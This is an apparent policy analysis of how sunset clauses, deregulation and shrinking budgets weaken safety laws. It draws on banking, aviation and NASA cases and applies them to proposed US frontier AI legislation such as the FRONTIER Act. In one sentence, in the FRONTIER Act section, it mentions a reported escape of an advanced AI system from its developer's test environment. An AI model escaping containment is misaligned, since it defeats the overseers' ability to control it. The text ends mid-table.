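In the US Senate, a minor bill usually passes by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objects to skipping the normal procedure. If one does object, the majority leader has to use scarce floor time on the bill and will often need 60 votes to end debate. A lone senator who can do almost nothing about a permanent law may therefore be able to end an expiring one by objecting once to its renewal.

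The risk of losing a law also compounds with each renewal. Suppose an AI law expires every three years and its supporters have an 80% chance of winning each renewal. The law's chance of surviving three renewals is 0.8^3, or about 51%. A permanent law with a 1% chance of repeal each year, roughly the rate at which the government ends young federal programs outright, has a 91% chance of lasting the same nine years.

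An expiry date can still be worth accepting, because legislators who would reject a permanent law sometimes vote for a temporary one, and three years of audits may be better than none. Renewal also gives supporters a chance to strengthen a law that nobody would otherwise have reopened.

### The state experiment

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by Common Cause, a group that lobbies for open government. The law gave regulatory boards closing dates. Staff reviewed each board, legislators held hearings, and the board closed unless the legislature voted to continue it. By 1981, 36 states had passed sunset laws of some kind.

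Sunset laws disappointed people who had hoped to shrink government. Colorado reviewed 13 boards in its first round and closed three small ones, and the reviews cost far more than the closures saved. Common Cause found in 1982 that states across the country had ended roughly one in five of the agencies they had reviewed, and that most of those closed were minor. Richard Kearney, a political scientist who surveyed the states in 1990, found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, partly because the reviews took so much work.

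One in five is close to the rate for federal agencies, most of which had no expiry date. At the rate David Lewis found, 18% of them would end within five years. The comparison is rough because a state board that licenses barbers is easier to close than a federal agency, but it suggests that state sunset laws did not cause mass closures.

Texas, which kept its system of expiry dates, shows why renewal was normal and how it could go wrong. In 2017 legislators fighting over unrelated bills went home without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. The governor called a special session, and the legislature quickly passed the renewal. Because nobody was willing to let the board expire, its renewal was useful leverage in the fight over other bills.

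State sunset laws required a review, made a committee responsible for it and gave it a place on the legislative calendar. Federal sunset provisions often set only an expiry date, so supporters of renewal have to secure time on the calendar and the votes themselves.

### Five federal deadlines

In September 1994 Congress passed the assault weapons ban, which covered many semiautomatic weapons and had a ten-year limit that helped it pass. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a bill that would protect gun makers from lawsuits. The National Rifle Association then turned against the combined bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban expired that September. Without the expiry date, the ban would almost certainly have survived 2004, because a majority of senators had just voted to keep it.

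**Chemical plant security.** The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began in 2006 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the places that held them. About 3,200 high-risk sites had to write security plans and admit federal inspectors. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, and the chemical industry's main trade group wanted it to continue. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to passing the extension by unanimous consent. The program lapsed within days, and inspectors could then only ask companies to keep up their security. Two years later Congress still had not revived the program.

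**Cyber threat sharing.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including antitrust liability, when they share information about hacking threats. It expired at the end of September 2025, as the federal government shut down. Paul, by then chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the law, had blocked attempts to renew it quickly. Congress revived it about six weeks later in the spending bill that ended the shutdown, and has since extended it again.

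These extensions were short. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the protections would expire again on September 30, the end of the fiscal year, unless Congress acted. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal.

**Drug-review fees.** Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses the money to hire reviewers and promises to meet deadlines for its decisions. The authority to collect the fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022. After Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart risks, Congress used the 2007 renewal to strengthen the law by letting the FDA order safety studies of drugs already on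 sale.

**Terrorism insurance.** After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress promised to share the cost of very large attacks for three years. It has extended the promise four times, although one senator's objection caused a 12-day gap at the start of 2015. The renewals made the program less generous. In 2015, for instance, Congress decided to double the industry losses needed to trigger federal help, from $100 million to $200 million.

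| Law | Affected industry | Recent event at the deadline | Bill that could carry it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | Against renewal | Columbine shooting, five years earlier | Gun-liability bill, which failed | Ended |
| CFATS, 2023 | For renewal | None | None | Ended |
| Cyber threat sharing, 2025 | For renewal | Major hacks in 2024 | Spending bill | Lapsed, then revived |
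| Drug-review fees, since 1992 | For renewal | Usually none | Its own bill or a larger one | Six renewals |
| Terrorism insurance, since 2002 | For renewal | None on the scale of 2001 | Its own bill or a spending bill | Four renewals, one late |

### What gets a law renewed

Industry support looks close to necessary for renewal. Every law in the table that Congress renewed had it, and the assault weapons ban, which expired, did not. But industry support isn't enough, since CFATS had it and still expired.

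Recent disasters seem to affect renewal less than one might expect. Congress kept renewing the terrorism insurance program although the government had never had to pay a claim, which is encouraging for anyone worried about quiet years. The cybersecurity information-sharing law, however, lapsed only a year after foreign hackers had broken into several large American phone companies.

Industry supported both CFATS and the cyber-sharing law, and the same senator held up the renewal of both. The clearest difference is that the cyber-sharing law was renewed as part of a spending bill that Congress had to pass to reopen the government. Attaching a renewal to another bill doesn't always work. Supporters of the assault weapons ban attached its renewal to a bill the gun industry wanted, but the industry chose to give up that bill for the time being rather than accept the ban.

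How quickly a lapse hurts somebody may matter even more. If the drug fee law expired, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers and companies would wait longer for decisions, so everyone involved starts working on a renewal well in advance. If the terrorism insurance program expired, lenders might hesitate to finance a skyscraper. When CFATS expired, the chemicals became a little less secure, but nobody could see any immediate effect, and each day without an attack made the program look less urgent.

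Five cases can't settle this, especially since two of them were chosen because they ended. Legislators can also attach a popular law's renewal to another bill more easily, so a renewal that gets attached may partly be a sign of support. Still, the pattern is bad news for AI audits and safety frameworks, which would end as quietly as CFATS did.

### The three-year clauses in the Great American AI Act

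The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents, and hire federally licensed auditors. It would also stop states from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models.

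Four major parts of the draft would end three years after enactment, each under its own clause: the preemption of state law, the transparency duties, the audits, and the section that gives CAISI a statutory basis. The Commerce Department's power to write regulations under the transparency section would end on the same day. The whistleblower protections have no expiry date.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* justifies only the expiry date on preemption, on the grounds that it would force Congress to "remain engaged" as the technology and the case law change. That makes sense for preemption, because developers who want to keep state rules away would have to ask Congress to renew it. The argument works badly for the audits. Few developers would lobby to keep being audited, so an expiry date puts no comparable pressure on Congress to act.

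The Cato Institute objected that "volatile political winds" could erase whatever the system had achieved by then. Advocates of stricter regulation have at least as much reason to worry. Obernolte and Trahan had themselves argued, in an article that DLA Piper quotes, that AI policy can only last if both parties write it. But to be renewed, even a bipartisan law needs enough people who care about it in the year it expires.

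Three years would also give Congress little time to judge the law. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, the first frameworks and audits would have been due by January 1, 2028, and the duties would have ended on January 1, 2030. CAISI's first annual report to Congress would have been due the same day as the first frameworks, so only the January 2029 report could have covered a full year of the system at work. Congress would then have had twelve months to decide, during a new president's first year in office. Roberta Romano would allow five or six years before a review.

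The law's short life would also make it harder to gain defenders. An auditing firm would have to apply for a license, write up its planned methods and recruit people who understand frontier models, all for about two years of guaranteed business.

CAISI already exists without a statute, so it could probably continue after the clause about it expires. But it would lose its power to license auditors, and the department could close it without asking Congress. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute's blog, describes a cautionary example from cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks, was based on an executive order. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating the attacks on the phone companies.

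### Who would fight for which clause

Reactions to the draft previewed a renewal fight. Roll Call reported that NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supported the effort but disliked its "aggressive auditing regime". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed preemption but praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control.

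After three quiet years, developers would probably ask Congress to renew preemption and drop the audits, while safety groups would ask for the reverse. Safety groups would have no major incident to cite, though near misses might help their case. Because the draft puts preemption and the audits in separate clauses, Congress could easily extend preemption in one sentence of a spending bill and let the rest expire.

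The shared deadline could also save the duties. If developers badly want preemption, a few determined senators could refuse to renew it unless the audits continue too. Preemption would then give the industry a reason to support the whole package, as the promise of faster reviews has given drug companies a reason to support fees. Safety advocates would need to be able to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one. They would also need to accept preemption in exchange, and many of them opposed it in 2026.

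### What the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, linked the bill to an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week. In a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Houchin called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

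The introduced version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) no longer contains the three-year limits. Its framework, audit and reporting duties and its preemption of state law have no expiry date. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no sunset for any of the bill's nine sections.

Preemption became permanent but narrower. It would cover transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and privacy law, and regulate how businesses use AI. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the change addressed the main concern of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill.

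Under the introduced bill's emergency section, only orders against particular models would expire. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one at most 90, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. An expiry date makes more sense for these orders than for audits, because the orders are severe and rest on facts that may change within weeks, and the developer has a strong reason to challenge them.

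Even permanent duties can come to cover fewer models and developers. The bill would let a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which models and developers it covers. Some increases would be reasonable, because inflation and cheaper computing will push harmless models over the old thresholds. But after a few quiet years, an official who wanted lighter rules could exempt a group of developers without a vote in Congress, and extending the rules to smaller models would require a new law.

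*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the commerce secretary could dismiss this official at will and that the bill provides no money. If the office stays empty, a permanent law could be weaker than a temporary one that has inspectors.

A separate Senate bill was still under negotiation in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block some releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could check it for an expiry date.

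### If only half the bargain survives

Under the June draft, Congress could renew the federal duties, the preemption clause, both or neither, and these choices would have very different results for frontier safety rules.

| What Congress renews | Federal duties | State laws on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Continue | Still blocked |
| Preemption only | End | Still blocked |
| Duties only | Continue | Enforceable again |
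| Neither | End | Enforceable again |

Safety oversight would weaken most if Congress renewed preemption but let the federal duties expire. Federal law would no longer require a framework or an audit from developers, and California, New York and Illinois still could not enforce their own rules on model development. State attorneys general would also lose the power the draft gives them to enforce the federal duties.

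Some law would remain. People could still sue under ordinary liability rules, and states could regulate AI products once they were on the market. California might argue that the report it requires on each new model survives because it concerns the model's release, although a court could disagree. Prosecutors could also pursue violations from before the expiry date, because a general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under temporary laws.

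The whistleblower section would remain in force after the duties expired, but it would be much less useful. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law on AI. Without the duties, a developer that skipped the tests in its framework would usually not be violating any such law, so an employee who reported the skipped tests might not be protected.

If Congress renewed only the duties, developers would have to obey both federal and state rules. A company might have to report the same incident to the federal government and California, and hire one auditor for the federal government and another for Illinois. Some of that work would be redundant, but state oversight could continue if a federal official stopped enforcing the federal rules.

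If the entire federal law expired, including its preemption of state laws, those state laws should become enforceable again without a new vote, because preemption stops a state from enforcing its law but doesn't repeal it. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1891, when it held that Kansas did not have to pass its liquor ban again after Congress removed a federal obstacle to enforcing it. The text of SB 53 fits this reading, because the act applies except where federal law preempts it.

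In practice the revival could be slow. The California office that receives incident reports would have had no frontier reports for three years, and the staff who understood them might have left. SB 53's threshold for computing power might be badly out of date. After three calm years, a legislature could decide it didn't want the law back, or a governor could decline to fund its enforcement.

The FRONTIER Act has no expiry dates, so it avoids this problem, but it has others. State laws could lose their force as soon as the bill passed, while the federal frameworks and audits would not be due for up to a year. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, one supporter asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready. The bill's preemption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law it has already passed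 isn't new. But in their summary, the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets.

The bill also has no clause that would end preemption if the federal duties failed. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that a court could strike down the transparency rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, and leave states permanently barred from replacing them. Budget cuts or non-enforcement would have much the same effect. One added sentence could make preemption apply only while the duties are in force, though a rule covering non-enforcement would be harder to write.

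For safety, the best combination would be permanent duties and preemption that expires. Developers would then have to return to Congress every few years to keep state laws preempted, and Congress could ask what the federal system had done in the meantime. Neither bill does this, and developers would have good reason to oppose one that did.

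## How deregulation reached finance, aviation and AI law

Congress and regulators have also loosened banking and aviation safety rules that had no expiry date. Both industries have long records of how safety rules change in the years after a disaster, but they support different conclusions about how dangerous loosening is.

### Dodd-Frank and the $250 billion threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. They also had to run stress tests, which simulate how a bank would fare in a crisis, and plan for their own orderly failure.

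Medium-sized banks thought the threshold was far too low. One of them was Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors. Its chief executive asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, and in May 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Fed could still apply the stricter standards to companies with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it chose a much lighter version for most of them, according to its later review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The largest banks kept their strict standards, so the 2018 law mostly reduced the number of banks covered.

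Nearly ten years had passed since the crisis. Party control only partly explains the timing. Republicans had won the White House and both houses of Congress in 2016, but the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and 16 Democrats voted for it. Many of them would probably have found that vote much harder in 2011, when voters were still angry at banks.

### What the Fed blamed for Silicon Valley Bank's failure

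Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Almost all its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, the day after the bank announced that it needed more capital, they withdrew over $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but California's regulator closed the bank first.

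The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of the review it published that spring, gives four causes. The bank's managers failed to control its risks. Supervisors underestimated the danger. When they found problems, they were too slow to make the bank fix them. Finally, the looser standards and a less assertive approach to supervision made it harder for supervisors to do their job.

Judging by the reviewers' own figures, the old rules might not have saved the bank, and the reviewers did not say that they would have. Under the pre-2018 rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have needed about $14 billion more in easily sold assets in February 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. That is a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. The old capital rules would have made the bank count $1.9 billion in losses on bonds it might sell, but not the roughly $15 billion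 in losses on bonds it planned to keep.

A static comparison like this leaves out one possible benefit of the old rules. A bank that had to publish its liquidity figures every quarter and start taking the Fed's stress test in 2020 instead of 2024 might have bought different bonds. The Fed's reviewers also made this point, though nobody can test it.

Supervision changed less visibly than the rules did. Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one, although no written policy required this. In 2021, for example, examiners told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a formal agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve also found that the number of supervision staff fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while the banking industry's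 assets grew by 37%. That left each employee with about 41% more assets to supervise.

Randal Quarles, the Fed's head of supervision from 2017 to 2021, had predicted something like this. In 2018 he said that changing the culture of supervision would be "the least visible thing I do" and also the most consequential, according to a letter from two Democratic senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Such a change would not have been visible in the statutes.

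### The defense of the 2018 law

Paul Kupiec, an economist who had worked at the Fed and the federal deposit insurer, told a Senate subcommittee that the 2018 law "had nothing to do with" SVB's collapse (*Supervisory Lessons from the SVB Failure*, 2023). He pointed out that the bank reported its growing bond losses in its public quarterly filings. By September 2022 those losses were almost $16 billion, against roughly $17 billion of core capital. Supervisors could see the problem without a special stress test, and they already had the power to make the bank act. In 2019, when more than 96% of the bank's domestic deposits were in accounts above the insurance limit, supervisors had given it the best possible liquidity rating.

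The failures of Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, within two months of Silicon Valley Bank's, support this defense. Neither bank had a holding company, so most of the standards that Congress relaxed in 2018 had never applied to them. Large uninsured deposits and rising interest rates could evidently bring down a bank without the 2018 law contributing.

The collapse counts against one argument for the law, that banks of this size matter too little to the financial system to need such strict rules. Officials feared that the run would spread to other banks, so they guaranteed even the uninsured deposits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

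In 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current head of supervision, hired the consulting firm Starling to review SVB's failure again. The preliminary findings, which Bowman presented in September, were that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 (Liezel Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion", in which examiners thought it safer for their careers to do nothing than to be wrong. Bowman said the looser rules had not caused the supervisors' delays in acting.

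This review warrants caution. Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules, and Quarles had chaired another Starling report published in April 2026. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal called that a conflict of interest. The Fed did not release the full report in September, and Campbell (2026) noted in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary version mainly reassesses three earlier government reviews.

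Despite the argument between Warren and Bowman, the 2023 and 2026 reviews both describe examiners who saw serious problems and hesitated. The argument is over whether senior officials taught them to hesitate. Bowman's point that Quarles had left by October 2021 is weak, because a habit of demanding more evidence could easily outlast the person who encouraged it. But the 2023 reviewers admitted that it was difficult to judge how much the change in culture had affected Silicon Valley Bank. Timid supervision probably made the bank's failure more likely, though the new threshold alone probably didn't cause it.

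### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

John Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) offers a theory of why financial reforms weaken. It starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a small group with a lot at stake will organize, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake usually won't. In finance, banks are the small group and ordinary investors are the large one.

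A crash changes this for a while. Investors are angry and paying attention, and politicians or activists, whom Coffee calls "political entrepreneurs", can win support by organizing them. Congress passes a reform, but then investors go back to their own affairs while the banks' lobbyists keep working. Because Congress leaves many details to agencies, the industry gets a second chance to influence the law when the agencies write rules, and a third when they decide how hard to enforce them. Coffee calls the resulting rise and fall in regulatory intensity the "regulatory sine curve".

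Downs also expected public attention to fall, but he put more weight than Coffee did on boredom and discouragement. In Coffee's account, opponents of regulation wait for the public to lose interest and know what to ask for when it does. For example, one section of Dodd-Frank would have forced banks to move some of their derivatives trading out of the subsidiaries that hold insured deposits. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of that section in a spending bill, with wording that closely followed a draft from Citigroup.

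The theory explains events after 2023 less well. By its logic, three of the four largest bank failures in US history should have started a new upswing. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements that July, but banks fought the proposal, and one critic in American Banker's *Don't rush to undo the tailoring of bank liquidity requirements* complained that it lacked a cost-benefit analysis. The proposal never took effect in that form, and by September 2026 Bowman had cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. One likely reason the failures had so little effect is that the government protected every depositor, so few voters lost anything. An AI incident just above the threshold of $1 billion in damage could have a similarly small effect on the law if insurers or the government quickly paid for the damage.

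AI also lacks the first half of Coffee's curve, in which a disaster leads to regulation, because California, New York and Illinois passed their laws without one. That may be reassuring, since it shows lawmakers can act before a disaster. But it also means the laws never had the support of a large group of angry victims, so developers who want to weaken them don't have to wait for public anger to fade.

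### Airlines kept their safety rules

Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes a US airline could fly and what it could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act ended those controls over several years. It did not change the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the separate agency that certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and inspects airlines.

Airline accident rates had been falling for decades before deregulation and kept falling afterward, although many people had expected airlines to spend less on maintenance once they had to compete on price. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous overall. Better engines, radar and training would have made flying safer anyway, so the improvement shouldn't be credited to deregulation.

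The worry about competition had some basis. In an earlier study, Rose had found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. In 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, a low-fare airline that had grown extremely fast since starting in 1993, crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. Investigators blamed a maintenance contractor, the airline's supervision of that contractor, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors or fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. Later that year, Congress ended the FAA's formal duty to promote the airline industry it regulated.

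Price competition put pressure on airline safety, but the safety rules mostly withstood it. This is encouraging for people who want to remove burdensome rules, if they can tell which ones are burdensome. That was easy in aviation because one agency controlled fares and another controlled safety. AI law has no such division. If the government takes a month to test a model before release, the testing might reveal a danger, but the developer also loses sales during that month.

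### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' own employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. For a long time it appointed those people individually. Under a 2005 rule, which it applied to Boeing from 2009, the FAA authorizes the company itself, and the company selects and manages the employees who do the work. The safety standards stayed in force, but more of the checking moved to the company whose product was under review.

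The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor led to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Several official inquiries looked at the FAA's part in this, and they did not fully agree:

- An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had too little knowledge of MCAS to judge it properly, partly because Boeing had spread the information across many documents. The panel thought the FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few engineers, and it saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who did certification work.
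- A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective. It recommended improving delegation and opposed abandoning it.
- The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had concealed important information and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient". They cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

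The experts have good reasons to defend delegation. The FAA relied on it throughout the safest period in the history of American flying, and if the agency had to check everything itself, it would need many more engineers and would have to hire them away from manufacturers. The FAA's specific mistake was probably to delegate so much of the work on MCAS that it no longer understood what it was approving.

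In early October 2018, more than nine years after the last major crash of an American airliner, Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more to manufacturers. The first of the two MAX crashes happened about three weeks later. The law came too late to have caused either crash, but it shows that Congress was willing to loosen oversight after years without a major accident. Congress tightened the rules again in December 2020, after the crashes.

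The loosening then resumed fairly quickly. The FAA had already taken away Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX jets when a panel blew out of one in flight in January 2024. By September 2025 the FAA was letting Boeing issue some of those certificates again, citing better production quality.

### Disasters decide which cases become famous

Like most of James Reason's examples, Silicon Valley Bank and the 737 MAX are famous because a disaster followed. When an agency loosens a rule and nothing happens, nobody opens an official inquiry. Anyone who learns about deregulation from these inquiries will therefore overestimate how often it leads to disaster.

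Suppose regulators loosen 100 safety rules, and each change raises the chance of a disaster over the next decade from 2% to 4%. On average, four disasters will follow, and investigators will find that each came after a rule was loosened. Two of the four would have happened anyway, but investigators could hardly tell which two. The other 96 changes will attract almost no attention.

A fair test would include cases where rules were loosened and no disaster followed, as well as disasters that happened without any loosening. Congress removed most price controls on railroads in 1980, and train accidents became much rarer over the following decades. Most of the medium-sized banks that benefited from the 2018 law are still in business. Credit Suisse had to meet the strict international standards for the world's most important banks, yet it collapsed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank.

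Inquiries are still good evidence of how loosening can cause harm. The Fed's interviews with examiners and the Boeing survey describe in detail a mechanism that could also operate in an AI testing office. But the gap of nine or ten years between the last disaster and the loosening is weak evidence, since it comes from two cases that people studied because they ended badly.

### AI rules loosened before they began

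Legislators and officials have already tried to delay, narrow or block several AI laws. No major AI incident has followed any of these attempts, so they were not selected as examples because of a famous disaster.

| Attempt | Status in December 2026 | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| EU delay to "high-risk" rules | Agreed in May 2026; main rules move to December 2027 | Cost and late technical standards |
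| Colorado's delays to its AI Act | Replaced by a narrower law that begins in January 2027 | Lobbying and cost |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Failed in the Senate, 99 to 1 | Lobbying and party agenda |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | In effect, but cannot cancel a state law by itself | Party control |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package meant to reduce paperwork. Some delay was reasonable, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

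The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, anticipated this in 2025, when it described how European officials under growing pressure were looking for flexibility that would weaken the laws' effect "without changing their letter". The Commission had already withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for harm from AI. The institute attributed the change in attitude to a rightward shift in elections, security concerns and pressure from the Trump administration. It did not list the lack of a major incident as a cause, though a disaster would surely have made the delay harder to defend.

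In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Businesses complained about the cost, negotiations over a compromise collapsed during a special session in August 2025, and legislators delayed the law to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with one that relies more on telling people when AI has influenced a decision about them. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office throughout, so a change of party can't explain the delay or the replacement.

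In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years by adding a clause to a large budget bill. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, recounts how it failed. To satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money. The new text mentioned $500 million but probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk for states that regulated AI. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who turned against it because it could block state laws that protect children and musicians. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

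That margin exaggerates the opposition. In her analysis for the liberal Center for American Progress, Nicole Alvarez, who strongly opposed the moratorium, blames its defeat on poor drafting and procedure and doubts that nearly every senator rejects the idea. Large technology companies and their trade groups had lobbied for it, but many Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed it, which supports the earlier guess that attorneys general would defend their power to regulate AI. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December 2025. Preemption has since returned in the pending federal bills.

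President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some broadband money. Only Congress or a court can stop a state from enforcing its statute, so the order works mainly by making state laws expensive to defend. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that December, Illinois passed a stricter law in July 2026, and California's SB 53 remains in force.

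### What the AI cases have in common

None of these four attempts followed the pattern of a disaster, a reform and a long calm. Congress raised Dodd-Frank's threshold almost eight years after passing the law. Colorado's legislators postponed their law about 15 months after the governor signed it, and the European Commission proposed its delay about 15 months after the AI Act entered into force.

They could move that fast partly because the rules had not taken effect. Companies had bought little compliance software and hired few compliance staff, regulators had no cases under way, and nobody had yet benefited from the protections. The groups that Patashnik expects to defend a law did not exist yet. A law is probably most vulnerable to this kind of delay before enforcement begins. That period ends on January 1, 2027 for the New York act and most of the Illinois act, but Illinois's audits will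 not start until a year later.

The rules that legislators delayed were also mostly about everyday uses of AI. The EU kept its duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Colorado's law was never about catastrophic risk. Rules on hiring and lending affect thousands of businesses, many of which complain to their representatives, while a frontier safety law affects perhaps a dozen developers and costs each of them little. Those developers can still lobby hard when they expect a law to slow them down. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but the AI Now Institute points out that 15 months later OpenAI was lobbying against the California bill that the governor later vetoed.

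Party politics may matter more in the next few years than it has so far. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied four AI laws in Colorado, Idaho and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties. AI was too new for either party to have a fixed position on it, and sponsors could steer their bills away from subjects the parties already disagreed on. Since then, lobbying has become better coordinated, and the arguments have moved from harmless steps such as studies to rules with real force. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted responded, and they examined only bills that passed, so early AI politics may have been less friendly than it looks in their data.

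If AI becomes a party issue, a frontier safety law could be safe in California but vulnerable in Washington, with or without incidents. The 2018 banking law suggests that quiet years would still help the law's opponents win votes from the other party. Republicans had wanted to loosen Dodd-Frank since 2010, and a change of party control gave them the opportunity, but they also needed Democratic votes. Ten years without a crisis made those votes much less risky to cast.

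## What happens to safety budgets and staff between disasters

Legislators usually have to pass a bill to weaken a safety law, but they can shrink a safety budget by keeping it at the same dollar amount. If an office gets $100 million every year and prices rise 3% a year, its money buys 26% less after ten years. A hiring freeze shrinks the staff in a similar way, because people retire or find other jobs and nobody replaces them. Neither change would show up in a count of repealed laws.

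The AI record covers only about three years, so older programs are a better guide to what happens over a decade. Useful figures exist for NASA's space shuttle program, which had two fatal accidents 17 years apart, and for the public health grants that Congress created after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

### The shuttle program between two accidents

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. NASA spent 32 months fixing the booster, opened a new safety office and moved shuttle management to its headquarters. It then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing.

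In early 1991, five years after the Challenger disaster, NASA set out to cut shuttle costs by 3% to 5% a year, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). The board traced this goal to a perception that NASA had overreacted to Challenger and built a bloated safety program with too many layers of inspection. By 1994 the agency had cut the shuttle's operating costs by 21%, and it made further cuts after that.

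| | 1993 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
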